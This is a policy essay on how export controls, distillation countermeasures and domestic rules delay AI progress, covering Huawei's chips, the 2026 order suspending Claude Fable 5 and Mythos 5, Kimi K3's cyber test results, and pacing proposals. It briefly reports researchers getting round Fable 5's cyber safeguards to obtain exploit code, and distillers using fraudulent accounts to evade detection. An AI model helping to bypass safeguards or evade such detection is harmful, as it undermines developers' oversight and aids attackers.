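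Beijing's more recent behavior is harder to interpret. Washington now allows some H200 sales, but Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, Tom's Hardware reports. That suggests Beijing would have protected Huawei whatever Washington did. But Washington had already changed its rules several times in three years, so Chinese leaders also had good reason not to rely on Nvidia again.

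Part of the disagreement is about what "sped up" means. The controls could have increased Chinese spending on chips, made good Chinese chips available sooner, or left Chinese laboratories with more compute than they would otherwise have had. Spending and patents are evidence only of effort. Total compute matters most for the delay to AI models, and if the lost imports exceed the extra domestic production, it can fall even while Chinese chip production grows rapidly.

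Ideally, an analyst would compare changes in spending, patents, output and quality in restricted industries with those in similar unrestricted ones. This is very difficult for AI chips because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and Chinese demand for the chips would have soared even without them.

### What Chinese companies did after a 2007 rule

An older American rule allows a much better comparison. In June 2007 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export certain dual-use goods to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them from the final version.

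*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 restricted products before 2007 with companies that had imported only the dropped products. The data run from 2000 to 2013.

| Outcome | Change after 2007, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Restricted goods imported from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
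| Restricted goods imported from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Number of active inventors | +30.4% |
| Suppliers' patent applications related to restricted products | +361% |

Buying from other countries did not replace everything the companies had lost, and they did more research of their own. They applied for more patents in both restricted and unrelated fields. The number of patents later granted also rose, which makes it less likely that the companies were just filing copies of foreign inventions.

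The last row covers Chinese suppliers of the restricted products. Their 361 percent increase started from a very low base. Each supplier filed 0.07 more related applications a year, so a hundred suppliers went from about two a year to about nine. The suppliers had to be identified from tax records that began only in 2014, so some may have won their customers after 2007 by inventing a substitute, which would exaggerate the effect.

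The comparison group is good but not perfect. Officials considered each product's military importance and whether other countries sold it when deciding which products to drop, and the Chinese government might have put more money into militarily important technology anyway. Liu and colleagues checked their results by pairing companies that had been similar before the rule. The increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

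The study is good evidence that export controls can increase innovation in the country they target, but it does not show that China got better products sooner. Sales at the affected companies fell by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the researchers leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology. One of ASML's most advanced lithography machines is also much harder to replace than most of the goods in the study.

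### Huawei's recovery after 2019

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. That August, Huawei launched the Ascend 910, an AI chip that was on paper about twice as fast as Nvidia's best at calculations with 16-bit numbers. TSMC manufactured it in Taiwan. In September 2020, a further American rule stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

In August 2023, Huawei surprised analysts with the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations of chips, which fit more transistors into the same area.) According to *Chapter 4: High Technology Competition*, from an online book, SMIC made the processor with older equipment, and a large share of the chips reportedly had defects. So Huawei needed about three years to get a Chinese replacement for TSMC, and the replacement was worse.

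Huawei's AI chips recovered more slowly and with a lot of foreign help. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei got around the controls by buying about $500 million of silicon wafers from TSMC through an intermediary. When engineers took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips that year, by Epoch AI's estimate, but many were not really domestic substitutes.

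Forecasts from both sides have turned out partly wrong. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, who support the controls, considered 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, but Huawei seems to have made that many. For 2026, the analysts assumed 2 million. *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy*, an October 2025 RealClearMarkets article critical of the controls, cited an expected 5 million. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million.

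The chips have also fallen further behind in quality. In 2019, with TSMC's help, Huawei roughly matched Nvidia in theoretical speed. Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei brought forward its plans for future chips in September 2026, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still expected it to stay about four years behind until 2030. Nvidia would probably have pulled somewhat ahead even without the restrictions, and poor software made the early Ascend chips less useful than their theoretical speed suggests. Still, it is hard to argue from this record that the restrictions have improved Huawei's chips so far.

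The controls have increased Chinese chipmakers' sales. Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from at least 90 percent in 2022 to 66 percent in 2024, and Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein expected it to drop to about 8 percent. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, some of which can pay for research.

More customers may also help Huawei fix its software. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Labs with no alternative to Ascend will find more of its faults and have more reason to help fix them. This is probably the most plausible way the controls could speed up the development of Chinese AI chips, though Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage.

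### The limits set by memory and lithography

Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to use this opportunity fully. Its most immediate problem is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

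| Memory in Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors.

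Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, will expand its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM would provide the computing power of only about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output. All of Huawei's 2026 chips, including those with foreign or slower memory, equal about 880,000 H100s. For two years, then, much of the growth in Chinese HBM may only replace the foreign memory that Huawei has used up.

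Lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon, limits how good each chip can be. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck.

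SMIC can still expand production of the kinds of chips it already makes. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and more advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuits to fit more transistors into a given area without printing them smaller. Its first phone chip with this design, in 2026, fit 54 percent more transistors into the same area. Most of the tools for bonding the layers are free of American export controls. At Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in early 2025 to 45 percent by the end of the year. China may well become good at stacking earlier than it would have without the controls. But Huawei doesn't plan to use stacking in an AI chip until 2030, while Nvidia will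 reportedly do so in 2028.

American limits on Nvidia's sales therefore give Huawei more customers, while limits on memory and chipmaking tools make it harder to serve them. Huang's argument is much stronger against the limits on Nvidia's sales, but even those add little Chinese production compared with the computing power they keep out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the rule permitting H200 sales could let in a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. Even if those imports had put every Chinese AI chip company out of business, Chinese laboratories would have had more new computing power that year than without the imports.

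### Open models after American announcements

Chinese laboratories might have made up for scarce chips by sharing more of their work or writing more efficient software. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this on GitHub, a website where programmers share code in projects called repositories. Programmers can "fork" someone else's repository, or make their own copy to adapt.

The researchers counted forks of repositories related to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in the weeks around four American announcements. Three were the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The fourth was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidized American chipmaking. On average, forks associated with China rose by 0.143 per repository per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven repositories. The average rise for the United States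 was 0.012.

The announcements may not have caused this association. With only four events, other news from the same weeks can easily distort the result. DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and many programmers would have copied AI code then regardless of American policy.

Jin and colleagues also had to guess programmers' locations from the time of day, assigning forks made before 6 p.m. to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records events in Coordinated Universal Time, so if they used those times directly, the Chinese group also includes forks made during the European working day and the American morning. Some of the apparent Chinese response could then have come from programmers elsewhere.

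A second result has a similar weakness. After October 2022, the number of Chinese papers on making AI work with less compute rose relative to the number of American ones. But the study compares the number of papers on each topic, so faster growth in Chinese AI research as a whole would produce the same result.

Even if the controls caused both changes, they might not have brought better Chinese models sooner. Many of the Chinese programmers were using American open models. Efficient methods can help a laboratory that is short of chips, but when Chinese laboratories publish them, American companies can use them too. China had been promoting open collaboration in technology since at least 2015, so some of its open models would probably have appeared without the controls.

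### A delay that China could win back by 2030

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how American policy and Chinese chip production could together change the compute gap, which it defines as the compute installed in the United States divided by the compute available to Chinese firms. Its baseline for 2027 is a sixfold gap, which is lower than some other recent estimates. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the gap at about sevenfold, and Parrack puts it at ninefold.

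In one scenario, US policy is "transactional", and Chinese companies can rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, the US government strictly enforces the controls and withdraws the H200 licenses. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

| American policy | Chinese chip expansion | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
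| Transactional | Weak | 7-fold | 5-fold |
| Transactional | Strong | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | Weak | 12-fold | 17-fold |
| Strict enforcement | Strong | 12-fold | 5-fold |

Strict enforcement has such a large effect in 2027 because Chinese companies still get so many American chips. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, as an H100 does with its server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips, which together have more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output.

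If, as before, Chinese compute grows fivefold a year and American compute is the same under both policies, the difference between a 7-fold and a 12-fold gap in 2027 equals about four months of growth. How this difference changes by 2030 depends on whether strict enforcement causes the Chinese expansion to succeed.

If China's expansion is weak under both policies, strict enforcement leaves China about nine months further behind in 2030 than the transactional policy would, compared with about four months if the expansion is strong under both. But if the expansion succeeds only because strict enforcement forces Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement adds no delay.

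Rhodium Group does not claim that enforcement would have this effect. The delay disappears only if a strong expansion is certain with strict enforcement and impossible without it. If strict enforcement raised the chance of a strong expansion from one in four to three in four, the average delay in 2030 would be about three months. If it did not change the chance, the average would be five to eight months, depending on what that chance was. These figures are probably too high, because the same conversion overstated the lag for Moonshot's models.

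A strong expansion also looks difficult. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, the chips Huawei makes in 2030 would provide as much computing power as 12 million to 18 million H100s. That would be at least 14 times Huawei's 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. On current evidence, strict enforcement would probably still be holding China back in 2030, though by less than supporters hope if it also speeds up Chinese chipmaking.

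After 2030, China could make up more of the lost time if the controls lead it to develop advanced lithography machines sooner. Chinese chipmakers could then make better chips as well as more of them. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay Chinese progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

The effect of new American export controls would also depend on where China gets its compute. With a fivefold gap under the transactional policy, Chinese companies would rent some of their chips from American firms, and Washington could still cut them off. If the gap were the same under strict enforcement, far more of China's compute would come from its own factories, so new controls would slow it much less.

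## Restrictions on AI models and their outputs

Chip controls make AI models harder to build. A government can also limit who may use an existing model. Most leading American models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and customers send requests over the internet. In June 2026 the US government applied an export control to such a service for the first time.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

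On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use either model. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone.

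The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the same standard, applied to every developer, would stop nearly all new model releases.

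| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order and shuts off both models |
| June 26 | The department lets listed organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

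The Commerce Department cited two legal powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets officials require a license when a product might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously been used to impose a license requirement covering every foreigner in every country.

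Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the department withdrew it before these questions were settled.

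### How long the order delayed anyone

Foreign and American customers both lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Both groups already had the model, so this was an interruption rather than a delay to its first release. If lost time counts as delay, the target delay and the home delay were equal.

Export controls do not normally affect domestic customers. This one did because Anthropic, like Netscape in the 1990s, could not easily distinguish Americans from foreigners, so it gave everyone only what the law allowed foreigners to have.

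The order could not delay the frontier in reaching the level of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already built them. It might have slowed work on the next model, since Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the two models for two weeks. But those employees still had older models, and other American laboratories kept working, so any delay to the frontier probably lasted days.

The specific behavior that prompted the order was already widely available abroad. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. If officials were worried only about that technique, the order denied foreigners almost nothing. But they may have feared that someone would find a broader way around the safeguards and reach abilities that no foreign model had. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, though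 it reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards found them extraordinarily strong.

A longer order would have kept foreigners from using Fable 5, but foreign companies could still have built an equally good model. The target delay would then have depended on how soon one of them did.

### Kimi K3 as a substitute

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, five weeks after Fable 5. It later published the weights under a custom license, TechInformed reports.

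NIST published the British and American cyberattack tests of Kimi K3 on July 23. The tests included some results for GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that had been the best open-weight model for cyber work in June.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

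ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web programs. To exploit a flaw fully, a model must become able to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, so it was a poor substitute for the American models at the most dangerous kind of work.

The network attack result is less reassuring. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in only one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in seven attempts. However, one success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulated network had a deliberately planted route in and no defenders. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the owner.

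The researchers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary Fable 5 customers would not have had access to that ability, because Anthropic's system blocks suspicious cyber requests and sends them to a weaker model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it may have been more useful to a foreign hacker than Fable 5. The order mostly denied foreigners Fable 5's other skills, such as ordinary programming.

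NIST did not convert Kimi K3's results into a lag in months, but Britain's AI Security Institute had done so for GLM-5.2. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In the network attack, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, though the institute considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

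The institute warned that future open-weight models might not keep up in the same way, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026. For October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which suggests that open-weight models did take somewhat longer to follow. The two organizations use different tests, which might also explain the longer lag.

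### The comparison with PGP

In June 2026 the news site TechCrunch compared the order with the government's earlier attempt to restrict PGP, the encryption program that spread abroad in 1991 despite export law. In both cases officials considered the software too dangerous for foreigners. But PGP's author could not have recalled the copies people already had, even if ordered to, whereas Anthropic could end access to Fable 5 on the day the order arrived because users never had their own copies.

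The comparison would fit Fable 5 much better if someone stole and published its weights. It already fits Kimi K3 fairly well. UK AISI points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, watch for misuse or stop people from removing the safeguards.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is harder to use than the encryption program PGP, which ran on a home computer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so running the model requires buying or renting many AI chips. A country short of chips could copy the model in hours but serve it to only a limited number of users.

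Developers can also use a closed model's answers to train another model, whereas people cannot learn to write encryption software such as PGP by collecting encrypted messages.

### How distillation works

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many problems, records its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The stronger model may have needed a lot of compute for trial and error before it learned to solve such problems, but the weaker model learns from the solutions without repeating the failed attempts.

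CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes further uses of a stronger model in training a weaker one. The stronger model can remove errors from the training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts so that the weaker model learns from its own successes. Competitors can do all this without the stronger model's weights, so protecting the weights from theft does not prevent it. Any customer with enough access can collect the model's answers, so a public release also helps competitors.

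Distillation has many legitimate uses, and American developers distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distill other companies' models without permission, often through fake accounts.

Training on another model's outputs can produce large gains on a narrow test. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model that initially solved less than 1 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 3 percent after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on worked solutions from American commercial models. On a harder set, it solved 11 percent after training on answers alone and only 12 to 16 percent after training on worked solutions.

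A model that starts near zero can easily improve a lot, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a large Chinese model that is already good at mathematics would gain. The experiment does show why many American companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. The small model learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full version, but it still learned something.

### How much Chinese progress came from distillation

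Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone.

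Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or pieces of words. By comparison, Epoch AI reports that developers can distill DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model using about 4 billion tokens. The exchanges clearly contained enough tokens to be useful, but that does not show how much the Chinese models improved.

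CNAS considers distillation a major threat and argues that successful companies would not invest so much in it without a benefit. This is reasonable, but distillation is cheap compared with training a model from scratch, so even a modest benefit would justify it. CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can measure the effect directly. Doing so would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

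Others think distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, has a smaller effect. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that these answers are a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but strongly disagrees that most Chinese progress depends on them. Interconnects expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model, but described much broader use by Moonshot and MiniMax.

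The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. American companies try to stop their public models from writing exploits, so a developer that trained on those models' outputs would have few good examples to copy. But Moonshot may have put its limited compute into skills that customers pay for. CNAS notes that the same two explanations could account for Chinese models' strength at programming and weakness at abstract puzzles.

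Epoch AI tentatively concludes, from patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the reduction is threefold and Chinese compute grows fivefold a year, losing distillation would set Chinese developers back about eight months. That is longer than the average Chinese lag, and converting compute into time this way has overstated delays from compute shortages before. A complete end to distillation would more plausibly delay the best Chinese models by a few months, and there is a good chance the delay would be close to zero.

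### Countermeasures and the delay of GLM-5.5

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defenses against distillation. A company can hide its model's reasoning, look for suspicious patterns of requests and ban the accounts behind them. These defenses are hard to maintain. CNAS describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Cloud companies that sell access to Claude may also have promised their customers not to share requests with Anthropic. The Jamestown Foundation reports that some Chinese researchers have published work on avoiding detection.

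The US government began to help in April 2026. In a memorandum, the White House accused mainly Chinese organizations of distilling American models on an industrial scale and previewed measures against them. A House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish the companies involved.

By November the defenses seemed to have slowed Moonshot's work. Constantin, summarizing a Reuters report, attributes this claim to a person familiar with the company. Moonshot then started distilling models from Google and Meta. Safeguards at two companies are much less effective if a third sells access to a similar model. They also cannot stop Chinese developers from distilling one another's models, including those already distilled from American ones.

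The clearest reported delay is to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which missed its planned November release partly because of the safeguards, according to one source. The model was to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4's base model, The Business Times reports. Such a large increase could easily cause delays by itself.

Z.ai had hoped to release the model by the end of the year, which would have made it one or two months late. The safeguards were only part of the reason, so they probably delayed it by weeks rather than months. If the launch slips into 2027, their effect will be difficult to separate from that of the November rule on rented compute. Either way, this is only a target delay.

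### The open-weight lag and controls on closed models

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months behind the best closed models on average. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, five months earlier.

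The extra month is too small a change to show that open-weight models are falling further behind, especially since the British institute found that the cyber gap was narrowing. The open-weight lag is shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese models, partly because some open-weight models are American.

A control on closed models can keep foreigners from a given level of AI only until an open-weight model reaches it, so the lag between closed and open-weight models roughly limits the delay such a control can achieve. If the June order had stayed in force and the lag had remained four months, foreigners would have had an open-weight equivalent of Fable 5 by about October 2026.

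That date is probably too early, because the lag is measured from past models, while the limit depends on how long open-weight models will take to catch up. scaling01 estimates that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch, which implies March 2027. But the order covered only Anthropic, so OpenAI or Google could have sold foreigners an equally good model before an open-weight one was available.

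A permanent rule covering every American developer would keep foreigners several months behind. The lag might also grow, because distillation would be harder if Chinese companies had to get the newest models through American intermediaries or steal them. Denying foreigners the use of a model can therefore also delay the development of an equally capable foreign model, but the size of this effect is very uncertain because the evidence on distillation is weak.

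Even a few months' delay could be useful to security officials. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. A rule against all foreign use would deny that time to defenders in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied businesses and governments lost access to Fable 5 without warning or contractual remedy, and recommend open-weight models as a hedge. Since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, repeated American orders cutting off access could push allies toward Chinese suppliers, much as reexport rules pushed European manufacturers toward Japanese parts in the 1980s.

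Chinese companies could also lengthen the lag by delaying the release of their models' weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, foreign customers could replace a closed American model only with a closed Chinese one, and Beijing could order the developer to shut it off.

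## How long a limit in one country could hold back frontier AI

Controls on chips and on foreign users leave American laboratories free to keep improving their models. A limit on the laboratories themselves could delay the global frontier, but no country has ordered its leading AI developers to stop. The domestic limits adopted so far mostly concern the sale and use of finished products, so they are weak evidence of what a halt would do.

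### Late launches in Europe and Italy's ban on ChatGPT

American companies have often released AI products in the European Union months after releasing them elsewhere.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
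| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |

Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not received enough information about the product. Apple blamed EU competition law for its own European delay. But companies also tend to launch first in the countries and languages where they have the most customers, so European rules probably caused only part of these delays. That part counts as home delay. The frontier delay is about zero, because the companies had already built the products and released them in other countries.

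At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Italians also used tools for bypassing internet blocks much more, so many programmers may have regained access within days, although some could have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

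The evidence that output fell is mixed. In a later study of more than 36,000 programmers, the same economists found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. Whether or not output fell, the ban interrupted Italians' use of ChatGPT for at most four weeks and did not slow OpenAI's research in California.

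### What light safety rules would cost

Most American proposals for AI safety laws have been far less restrictive than a ban. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated how much such laws would reduce the American lead over China. The bills he considered would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties.

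Alexander starts from a tenfold American lead in compute, which he equates to one or two years. He estimates that a company would spend about $25 million on safety tests and $25 billion to $75 billion on training a future model. People at AI laboratories told him that, with staff time, complexity and delay included, the rules would add about 1 percent to training costs. He allows another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. If training costs 2 percent more, the tenfold lead shrinks to 9.8-fold.

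If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 2 percent loss equals four or five days of growth. This result hardly depends on the size of the lead, estimates of which vary widely. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of the world's compute at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of about six. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three, although the gap in computing power would be larger.

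Alexander's figure of one or two years is also longer than the measured lag of Chinese models, which has averaged seven months. One reason the lag is shorter is that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, as RAND points out. A country with much less compute can still do a few large training runs.

The estimate of the added cost matters more. Alexander considers the possibility of ten rules that each add 10 percent to the cost of training, instead of 1 percent. Together they would double the cost, which equals about five months of growth and would use up most of a seven-month lead.

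Chip sales to China would have a larger effect than the safety rules Alexander expects. He cites a projection that large-scale sales would cut the American lead in compute added during 2026 from at least tenfold to about twofold. Converted to time in the same way, that is a loss of at least a year. This conversion has overstated delays from compute shortages before, but it would overstate the delay from safety rules in the same way, so the comparison still holds.

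A percentage of training costs is a poor measure of the burden of rules that take time. A law that made companies wait three months before using each new model would delay them even if the tests were free. How much such a law delayed the frontier would depend largely on whether it covered use inside the company. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their deployment. Such a law could keep a dangerous model from the public for a long time. But if it applied only to public releases, the company could keep using the blocked model to develop the next one, and the frontier would not be delayed.

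### Waits, caps and pauses proposed in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing" automated AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, rather than asking the United States to slow down alone. The Institute for Progress, which counts more than 1,300 signers, notes that the request is vague enough to cover many different policies.

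Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to improve the next generation of models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models safer. His plan involved placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China.

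In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future models. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

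Critics thought a 14-day wait was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to less than three months.

The AI Futures Project, which favors a much longer slowdown, has modeled several of these measures. Some of its estimates are in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and another is in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

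| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to AI as good as the best AI researchers; 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months to AI as good as the best AI researchers; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
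| Limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement |

Postponing one training run causes so little delay because the company's other research continues. A waiting period causes more delay because it applies to each generation of models in turn, so every generation starts later. Lifland generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, so a real law would probably cause less delay. The estimates are uncertain, and they all come from one group's models of how AI research might speed up.

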